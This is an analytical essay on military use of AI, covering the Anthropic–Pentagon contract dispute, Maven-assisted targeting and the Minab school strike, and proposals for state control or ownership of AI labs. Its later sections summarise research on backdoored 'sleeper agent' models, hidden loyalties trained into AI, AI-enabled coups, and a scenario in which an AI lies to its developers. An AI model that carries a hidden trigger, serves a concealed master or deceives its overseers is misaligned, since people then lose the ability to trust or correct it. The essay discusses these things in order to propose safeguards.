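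OpenAI may have kept more practical control than Anthropic had. If OpenAI's description of the deal is accurate, its filters can block a request, and it can switch off a model that runs on its own cloud. Anthropic's contract had stricter terms, but the company had no means of intervening. The department blacklisted Anthropic over a power to interfere that it did not have, then signed with OpenAI, which seemed to have some of that power. This suggests that officials cared less about technical control than about who would make the final decision on what was permitted.

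### The officers and engineers who supported Anthropic

In the D.C. Circuit, outside groups filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one, by Thayer, supporting the government. Many of Anthropic's supporters had their own reasons to want limits on the government's power over contractors, so the count is a poor measure of opinion. But two of them had little obvious reason to side with the company.

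A group of former service secretaries (the civilians who run the Army, Navy and Air Force) and retired senior officers argued in a brief that Hegseth was misusing his authority to punish a private company, and that this harmed the rule of law on which the armed forces depend. Retired officers can speak much more freely than serving ones, so the brief does not show what commanders in general think. Trump, Hegseth and Michael are also all civilians, and the case is mainly about how much power civilian leaders have over a supplier.

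The other group consisted of employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed in their personal capacities. Their employers stood to gain the business Anthropic was losing. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and how it could lead to "catastrophic misuse". If engineers learn that a warning about their product can get their company blacklisted, officials will hear fewer warnings. This would also harm the military, which depends on suppliers to tell it what their products cannot do.

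### Elected government and the right to refuse

The best argument for the government is that it is accountable for how it wages war. Voters can remove a president who fights badly and Congress can cut off the money, but neither has such power over Amodei. Another executive could also set very different limits. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. People who admire Anthropic's prohibitions might object to a supplier that refused to help defend Taiwan because it had factories in China. If an army depends on several models, each with its own rules, a commander may not know which of them will work when needed.

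On this view, Anthropic should have taken its concerns to Congress. If American law allows too much surveillance, elected politicians should change it for every company and agency, and a clause in one company's contract is a poor substitute.

The best argument for Anthropic is that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. The department could still fight however it liked using another company's model, and Amodei offered to help it switch. An engineer who believes a bridge will collapse should not have to certify it, even if the customer is an elected government. Refusal is also one of the oldest protections against abuse of power. If a model can replace most of the people a government would need to spy on its whole population, the company that makes it may be one of the few parties left that can refuse.

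Limiting the military to "lawful" uses also restricts it less than it appears to, because in practice the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret, and courts may not hear about their decisions for years. A supplier that accepts an "all lawful uses" clause is trusting those lawyers' judgement in advance. This is reasonable for most equipment, but less so for a tool that could make secret surveillance of everyone affordable.

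Both principles can hold if the government may choose its suppliers and they may choose their customers. Hegseth could have ended the contract in February, and even Lin would have let him. He went beyond the first principle when he tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, because the government can decide how to fight a war without controlling where a contractor's accountants buy software. Anthropic would have gone beyond the second if it had insisted on approving individual operations, which Michael says it did and Amodei denies.

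The compromise works less well if one developer is far ahead of the others. The department could do without Claude because it had models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If only one company had a model capable of winning a war, its refusal would be a veto, and few presidents would accept one. The president would have a strong reason to use the Defense Production Act or take over the company. A developer's freedom to refuse therefore depends partly on having competitors who might accept, so its refusal alone will rarely prevent the use it objects to.

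Congress could write limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance into law. A contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would then hold the department to those limits, whichever company supplied the AI.

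## How armed forces have used AI to choose targets

Armed forces were using AI to find targets long before Anthropic and the Department of War fell out over contract terms. On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Claude was still the main AI tool at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, because it had become too embedded in classified systems to remove. This war and Israel's earlier campaign in Gaza are the best evidence so far of how commanders use AI in war.

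### How a targeting system works

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built after Google left Project Maven in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps from collecting sensor data to carrying out a strike.

1. Maven gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and puts it all on one map. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources.
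2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around anything that might be a target.
3. An analyst checks the label and decides whether to take the object further.
4. The software ranks the available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A user picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Language models such as Claude let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Reports differ on how close this comes to choosing targets. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. According to Hvylya, which cites the Washington Post, Maven and Claude together suggest targets, rank them by importance and supply their coordinates. The reports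 may differ partly because they use different definitions of when a suggestion becomes a target.

Maven saves much labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq War targeting team that was famous for its efficiency and had more than 2,000 staff. Commanders can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to hit more targets.

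### The campaign against Iran

American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, which CSIS says was ten times what they could have managed before Maven. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By 9 April, Central Command had counted more than 13,000, according to Vision of Humanity. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that Israel had hit roughly half as many targets in the opening days of its Gaza campaign as were hit in the opening days in Iran.

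A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent longer on each, because many teams worked at once and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list in advance. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". His assurance does not cover how long they would have to decide. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the time for reviewing a target was "exceedingly small".

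Feldstein also thinks that American leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with winning. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. But Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. A tool that produces targets quickly makes it easy to measure a war by the number of targets hit, and a commander can't learn from Maven when another thousand strikes would achieve little.

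### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images had for years shown a wall, separate entrances and a playground, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Some intelligence analysts noticed the change, but it never reached the military's main targeting database.

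American officials have publicly admitted very little of this. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. The military said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, but by June it had not officially admitted harming civilians, according to Airwars (2026).

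Unnamed sources have said much more:

- A preliminary inquiry found by 11 March that the United States was responsible. A person familiar with it told WRTV that Central Command had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.
- Three people told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were in the Pentagon's own targeting software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
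- Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had suffered staff cuts, did not assess the site.
- People who spoke to Semafor blamed humans and not AI, as the title of *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* puts it.

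The last two accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update the database, Maven passed on the error, and other people who had reason to check it did not. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, and none of these accounts suggests that the software launched the missiles. But human approval adds very little protection when the person relies on the same wrong record as the software.

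Anthropic's contract would not have prevented the strike either. The company had refused to let Claude run weapons without human control, but a human apparently controlled the strike in Minab. These accounts also do not show that Claude, as distinct from the rest of Maven, helped select the school.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's armed forces used at least two systems to generate targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One of them, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 in a day.

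Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli military, rated people by how likely they were to be militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet critical of the government. They said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Early in the war in Gaza, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time, and commanders then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers also said the military would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

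If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the military did not attack everyone on the list. According to the officers, commanders measured the error rate and decided to accept it, whereas Responsible Statecraft describes Israeli forces as having largely ignored it. Better technical understanding would not have changed the commanders' decision.

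The Israeli military denied much of the story. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers weighed the expected harm to civilians each time. Abraham's sources were anonymous and may have described the practice of some units rather than all. But the military has not published the review times or error rates that would settle the matter. Kochavi's figures also support the claim that the number of targets rose enormously.

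### Whether AI makes strikes more precise

The military argues that these systems should spare civilians as well as save time. Tired analysts miss things, and drones used to record far more video than anyone could watch. A commander who can see where civilians are and which weapons are nearby can wait or choose a smaller bomb. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing, not mistakes.

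According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models are probably better, and an analyst working with the software may do better than either alone. The Pentagon could show this by publishing current results, but both it and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in Iran.

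*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's models had reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where American forces began using them in December 2017. This is weak evidence that AI caused harm, because it remains classified which strikes used Maven. Shabibi's clearest example comes from Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack on a vehicle that Maven had detected and human observers had missed. The detection did not identify the people inside. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim.

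Guided missiles have the same limitation. Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons directly struck the school in Minab and 12 structures in the compound next door, so the missiles seem to have hit the places they were aimed at.

Minab also provides the best argument for using more AI. A program that compared each target with recent satellite images or an online map might have flagged the playground. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for such automatic checks. Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. AI could probably make strikes more precise if commanders wanted precision as much as they have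 wanted speed.

### The rules for commanders

The law of armed conflict applies to a strike whether or not AI proposed it. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions, including checking what the target is. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence in Minab broke this last rule.

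The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Proving that an individual committed one would be harder. If everybody involved honestly thought the school was a military building, nobody meant to attack a school, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The ignored warnings matter because an officer who has been told that a record is out of date has a much weaker excuse for trusting it.

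The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves before the military develops or fields them. Maven only recommends targets, so that review largely does not apply to it. The directive sets no minimum time for a person to consider a recommendation.

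Commanders also have military lawyers to advise them on whether they may attack a target. A lawyer can stop an attack that is plainly disproportionate, but will probably approve an attack on a school if the file lists it as a military base. A lawyer with hundreds of files a day has little time to check whether they are correct.

Military courts can try an officer for dereliction of duty even if the failure was only careless, but they seldom do so over a mistaken strike. An American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but prosecuted nobody. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, it disciplined no one. Accountability for mistaken strikes was therefore weak before AI played much part in them.

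### What happened after the strikes

The military opened a formal investigation into the Minab strike within two weeks and planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried it out, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further study.

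This may be true, but the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school's site, an official told the Associated Press in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has punished anybody.

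Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the midterms, but people voted without the official account of its worst known mistake. The main argument for leaving military AI to elected leaders and their officers is that the public can hold them responsible. The public cannot do this well if those leaders decide when it learns what happened.

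The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over starvation and attacks on civilians in Gaza. The warrants do not concern targeting software, and Israel rejects the court's jurisdiction.

### What a developer owes

A developer has no comparable duty to check a target. A supplier who knowingly helps to commit a war crime can be convicted. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death for supplying the poison gas used at Auschwitz, but prosecutors had to show that he knew how the SS was using it. When a model runs on a classified network, its developer cannot see what officers type and will rarely know enough to be guilty, so having less oversight reduces the developer's legal risk.

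Civil lawsuits are also unlikely to succeed in American courts. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because Congress had not allowed claims arising from combat. The makers of Maven and Claude would probably rely on this ruling if families from Minab sued them.

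The only limits on Claude were therefore those Anthropic had negotiated. Abiri adds that the company's published "constitution" for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and when it should refuse, does not necessarily apply to the versions it supplies to the military. He credits Anthropic with resisting the government harder than any other AI company has, but thinks the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

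A modest improvement would be to tell developers when their systems contribute to a mistake. Aircraft manufacturers help investigate crashes because they know the machine and can fix it, but this role does not let them decide where airlines fly. A contract could give an AI company's staff with security clearances a similar role after a strike like the one in Minab, without giving them a veto over future strikes.

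## Who could seize power with AI, and what government ownership would change

About 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting staff of more than 2,000, so commanders no longer needed the cooperation of the rest. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if this trend continues until AI can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

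### Why coups have needed so many people

People plotting a coup need soldiers to control the streets, police to arrest opponents, technicians to keep the power stations running, and civil servants to keep coming to work. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. Plotters also can't safely ask people beforehand whether they would help, so they often learn who is on their side only once the coup has begun.

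President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea ran into this problem on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Legislators climbed the fences and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, less than three hours after he had declared it. Yoon had the army and surprise on his side, but he needed hundreds of people to keep legislators out of parliament, and too few of them tried hard enough.

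Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd because they fear for their careers or have relatives in it, but an armed robot would have neither reason to refuse. A plotter would not have to replace every soldier, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army waited to see who would win. No army has enough capable robots for this yet, but a government could already use language models for much of the work of watching its opponents or running a ministry whose staff had walked out.

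### Which routes are open to whom

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems.

A head of state is best placed to get AI that is openly loyal to them. Soldiers and officials in a democracy owe their loyalty to the constitution, but an AI system follows whatever instructions its controllers build into it. A president could order that military AI obey the commander in chief and describe this as respecting the chain of command. A general could try the same within one command, but would need civilians to approve the purchase and could be dismissed within a day. A company's chief executive would still have no troops, even after replacing the staff with loyal AI to avoid the kind of revolt that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

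The developer is well placed to give an AI a hidden loyalty, because the loyalty has to be put there during training. The AI would appear to serve its users while secretly serving someone else, perhaps for years, until an army had come to depend on it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that something similar is possible. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The trigger was crude and the models were weak by today's standards, and there is no public evidence that anyone has planted a loyalty in a commercial model. The government's lawyers raised a similar fear when they argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude.

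A general or president who wanted to give an AI system a hidden loyalty would need help from people who train models. That help would be much easier to get if the government ran the project itself than if the developers were separate companies.

Company leaders already have exclusive access to the best systems, at least for a while, as Anthropic's did with Mythos. This advantage can arise without anyone planning a coup, because a company may hold back a dangerous model for good reasons. Officials could get the same advantage through a secret agreement with a developer.

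| | Company chief | General | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Could replace the company's staff, but commands no troops | Could replace troops in one command, if civilians paid for it | Could order it across the armed forces and the civil service |
| Hidden loyalties | Could have them trained into products that others rely on | Would need a developer's help | Would need a developer's help or a state project |
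| Exclusive access | Has it now, between training and release | Possible for a few, such as the NSA's director | Possible through a secret agreement or a state project |

A president and a company chief acting together would have all three routes to seizing power. This is a reason to worry about the two becoming too friendly, a risk that people tend to overlook when they debate which of them should be in charge.

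### The committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* imagines this kind of partnership. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, China steals its model, and the US government starts working more closely with the company. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their AI is lying to them. Company leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to return to a weaker model, even though they would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

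The scenario has two endings. In one, they press on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down, combine the country's leading AI projects and bring in outside researchers, who help them build a superintelligence that does what it is told. An oversight committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials controls the system. Its members use their power largely for good and release the AI to the public.

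This happy ending depends on the committee's goodwill. *AI 2027* warns that a group in this position could use loyal AI to entrench itself, and could then ignore courts, voters and former friends. Executives and officials on the same committee can watch each other, but they could also agree on something that everyone outside the committee would hate. The scenario is a story, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of this is. It does show that developers could solve the technical problem of making AI obedient and still leave the political problem of whom it obeys.

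### Safeguards and objections

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set rules against misuse that bind their own leaders, check models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups. They want governments to limit their own uses of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's model would then affect only part of an army.

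*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that democracies should spread data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain among themselves, so that no one country holds them all. They also worry that people would have too little time to respond to a crisis. They calculate that if the twentieth century's technology had arrived ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. By comparison, South Korea's legislators took nearly three hours to vote against martial law in 2024.

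One objection to this analysis is that AI could make coups harder. A model trained to refuse illegal orders might be a more dependable check than a frightened conscript, and it could refuse in every unit at once. But if the developer decides what the model refuses, this looks like the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting. The D.C. Circuit counted the refusals built into Claude as evidence of a supply-chain risk, and an administration could use the same reasoning against a model that would not help with a coup. Congress could avoid this by requiring such refusals, so that neither the company nor the president could remove them alone.

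Another objection is that a plotter would have to trust the AI. Developers have had trouble keeping their models inside test environments, and someone who had replaced an army with such models would have few people left to restrain the AI. This might deter a careful plotter, but it gives the public little protection, since a reckless one could lose control of the AI and leave everyone else to deal with it.

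Sharing the best models with more people makes a coup harder, but it also gives criminals and spies more chances to get them. Anthropic restricted Mythos to reduce that risk, and it would be odd to criticise the company for both the restriction and the risk. A sensible compromise is to share strong models with auditors, legislators' technical staff and competing laboratories before releasing them to everybody.

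The biggest uncertainty is how soon AI could replace enough people to help someone seize power. There has never been an AI-enabled coup, so the analysis rests on reasoning about incentives and abilities. But most of the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm a coup would do, and they would be much harder for a government to introduce after someone had gained the advantage they are meant to prevent.

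### One project or several

Some people would respond to these dangers by moving the most advanced AI work into a single government project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and colleagues compare this with leaving the work to several companies. Their best guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate too much power, but they are very uncertain. Hadshar also co-wrote the analysis of coups, so the two works are not independent.

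A single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also slow down separate companies and teams inside one project might still compete. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's computing power could give the United States a bigger lead and more time to be careful. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and American politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to tell voters that they were pausing it.

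The effects on security are also mixed. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would also be the most attractive target. In Forethought's view, the government could instead help several companies secure their models. Anthropic has admitted that companies probably can't stop the best state hackers on their own, which supports the case for such help whether or not the government owns the project.

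The strongest argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind, and it would be closer to the president. Legislators could write in checks and balances, but competition limits a company even if politicians stop supporting the rules. Forethought said it had seen no convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring its checks once it had become hugely powerful.

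In one design, the central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. In another, companies would stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much stronger model. Both are better than an unregulated race or a secret monopoly, and Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions matters more than the number of projects.

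### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers can make the choice clearer. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2% chance of catastrophically misusing its AI over the next few years, and that these chances are independent. Each developer avoids catastrophe with probability 0.98, so all five avoid it with probability 0.98^5, or about 90.4%. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

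1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

A single state project is safer only if its risk is below 9.6%, so it could be more than four times as risky as any one company and still be the better choice. This calculation underlies the argument that fewer projects mean fewer chances for something to go wrong.

But the developers affect each other's behavior. Each may behave better than it would alone if they inspect each other's models and hire each other's whistleblowers, though each may cut corners if they race.

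| Illustrative assumption | Risk for each developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have no effect on each other | 2% | 9.6% |
| Scrutiny by rivals halves each risk | 1% | 4.9% |
| Racing doubles each risk | 4% | 18.5% |

A state project with a 7% risk would be safer than five racing developers but more dangerous than five that scrutinized one another effectively. Nobody knows the real numbers, and developers can race and scrutinize one another at the same time. So far there is better evidence of racing than of useful scrutiny, since Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Rivals do limit exclusive access, however. When Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography, neither could count on keeping the discovery to itself.

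The formula also assumes that the five developers' failures are independent, but a war or a president who pressures them all could push them to misuse AI together. Their failures would then tend to coincide, which would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe. Another weakness is that the formula treats every misuse as equally bad. Four developers with similar systems might be able to stop a fifth, whereas a state project would have the army and police on its side and perhaps no equal in the country. If rivals could stop half of all attempts by a company, the 9.6% risk would fall to 4.9%, and the state project would have to be correspondingly safer.

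### Control without ownership, and a project shared with allies

Governments could reduce the number of dangerous projects without owning any. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd dismisses nationalisation as too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI is close. He hopes instead that the United States and China might cooperate to keep AGI from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could offer other countries a share of the wealth from AGI in return for not developing it. Herd admits that AI would make such an agreement easier to enforce but would also make the enforcers more dangerous.

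He notes that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and moderately slowed the spread of missiles, but failed to control cryptography. A trained model is a file, like cryptographic software, which suggests it would be hard to control, but the chips used to train it are more like uranium. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced AI chips.

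Belfield would use this bottleneck to set up a partnership among the United States, its allies and AI companies. Members would join partly to get chips. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Training would move to a few heavily guarded sites. Finally, the partnership would seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by either a technology company or one country.

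The main attraction of a partnership with allied governments is that a president could not use the system without their agreement. The rule aboard the submarine B-59 required agreement among officers, and a partnership would require it among states. But the allies would need real power to refuse, such as control of some of the chips or part of the code needed to run the model. If everything were in Nevada, an American president could ignore them. A partnership that absorbed every other project would also lose the benefit of outside rivals.

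Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would be desirable if the first AGI project might become something like a world government. It favours a project led by a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting shares for each country and an explicit time limit on the arrangement. The time limit is a good idea, because few people would want terms that the first members negotiated in a hurry to become permanent. But the limit would be difficult to enforce against members who had become far more powerful in the meantime.

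### The talk of equity stakes in 2026

American politicians have mostly discussed a much simpler idea, government ownership of shares in AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, called for the government to take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies and have seats on their boards, according to the Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*. President Trump announced on 10 June that his administration was also exploring stakes, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table*. He said that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics, as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*.

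The idea divided Trump's own circle. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, also warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* then responded to news that the administration was moving to take 5% of OpenAI.

Owning shares is a poor way to control AI. The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's board comes from its special class of stock, not from its 26% stake. If a government held 5% of the ordinary shares, they would be worth about $25 billion at the price set in October 2025, but the government would have no power to stop a release. Half the shares and several board seats, as Sanders proposed, could give the government real influence, depending on how many directors it chose.

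A stake would also give officials a reason to want the company to grow. If regulators blocked a dangerous model, the Treasury would lose money, and so would any public fund that relied on the dividends. The government might favour the companies it partly owned when awarding contracts. The public would get a share of the profits, which is reasonable to want if AI takes many people's jobs, but a tax could provide that without making the regulator an investor.

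The Cato Institute also wants Congress to clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers over AI companies. This may matter more than government stakes in those companies, since Trump and Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business when the government owned no shares in it.

### Nationalisation

Some company leaders have expected a full government takeover for a while. Greg Brockman's 2017 plan for OpenAI ended with a "Government project", and Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman musing that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned other executives about public anger and told them that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the laboratories, according to Fortune (2026). Karp has an interest in the outcome, because Palantir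 sells the software through which the military uses the laboratories' models.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes the case for nationalization from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo that calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Jacob Coxon, who quit the company because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model over a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. He has a good point, though, that if the engineers believe their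 own estimates, it is strange to leave the decision to their employers.

Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout, so he explained in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act as leverage. Current law doesn't support this. The act lets the government put its own orders first, which is very different from taking ownership, and the Constitution requires compensation when the state takes private property. In 1952 Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could pass a law to buy the companies, but at current valuations this could cost trillions of dollars.

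In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) suggest that the government take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, when they would be cheaper to buy. The government could then align the companies' models with democratic values instead of profits. The plan leaves open who would define those values from one administration to the next.

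This is the main weakness in Ackerman's case too. He wants the public to control AI and dislikes how closely the companies already work with the security agencies. But a government seizure of the companies in November 2026 would have put their models under Trump and Hegseth, who had just spent months trying to remove two limits on military use. Trump's supporters have the same reason to worry about the next president. Even the civilian custody of atomic bombs that Congress set up in 1946 lasted only about a decade.

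Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies, technical approaches and uses deserved support, and that the country would lose the discoveries that come from competitors trying different things. He also fears for free speech, because people increasingly use AI to read, write and learn about politics, and a state that owned the models could shape the answers. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

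Thierer is persuasive about ordinary uses of AI. A government department has no good reason to run a chatbot that helps teenagers with chemistry. He is less persuasive about systems that could help someone seize power, because competition rewards companies for selling the best product but does not by itself penalize them for risking a catastrophe that has not happened yet. A government could take custody of a few exceptionally dangerous models and leave most of the industry alone.

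### The case for building no such system

Others think neither companies nor states should build the most powerful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so it makes no difference who is in charge of it. If they are right, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would be able to control a superintelligence, even after winning a dispute over who should.

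*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the same institute, makes the more modest argument that governments should keep the ability to halt dangerous AI development, even if they don't think a halt is justified today. Under the system it describes, states would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, restrict some research, and verify that other states were doing the same.

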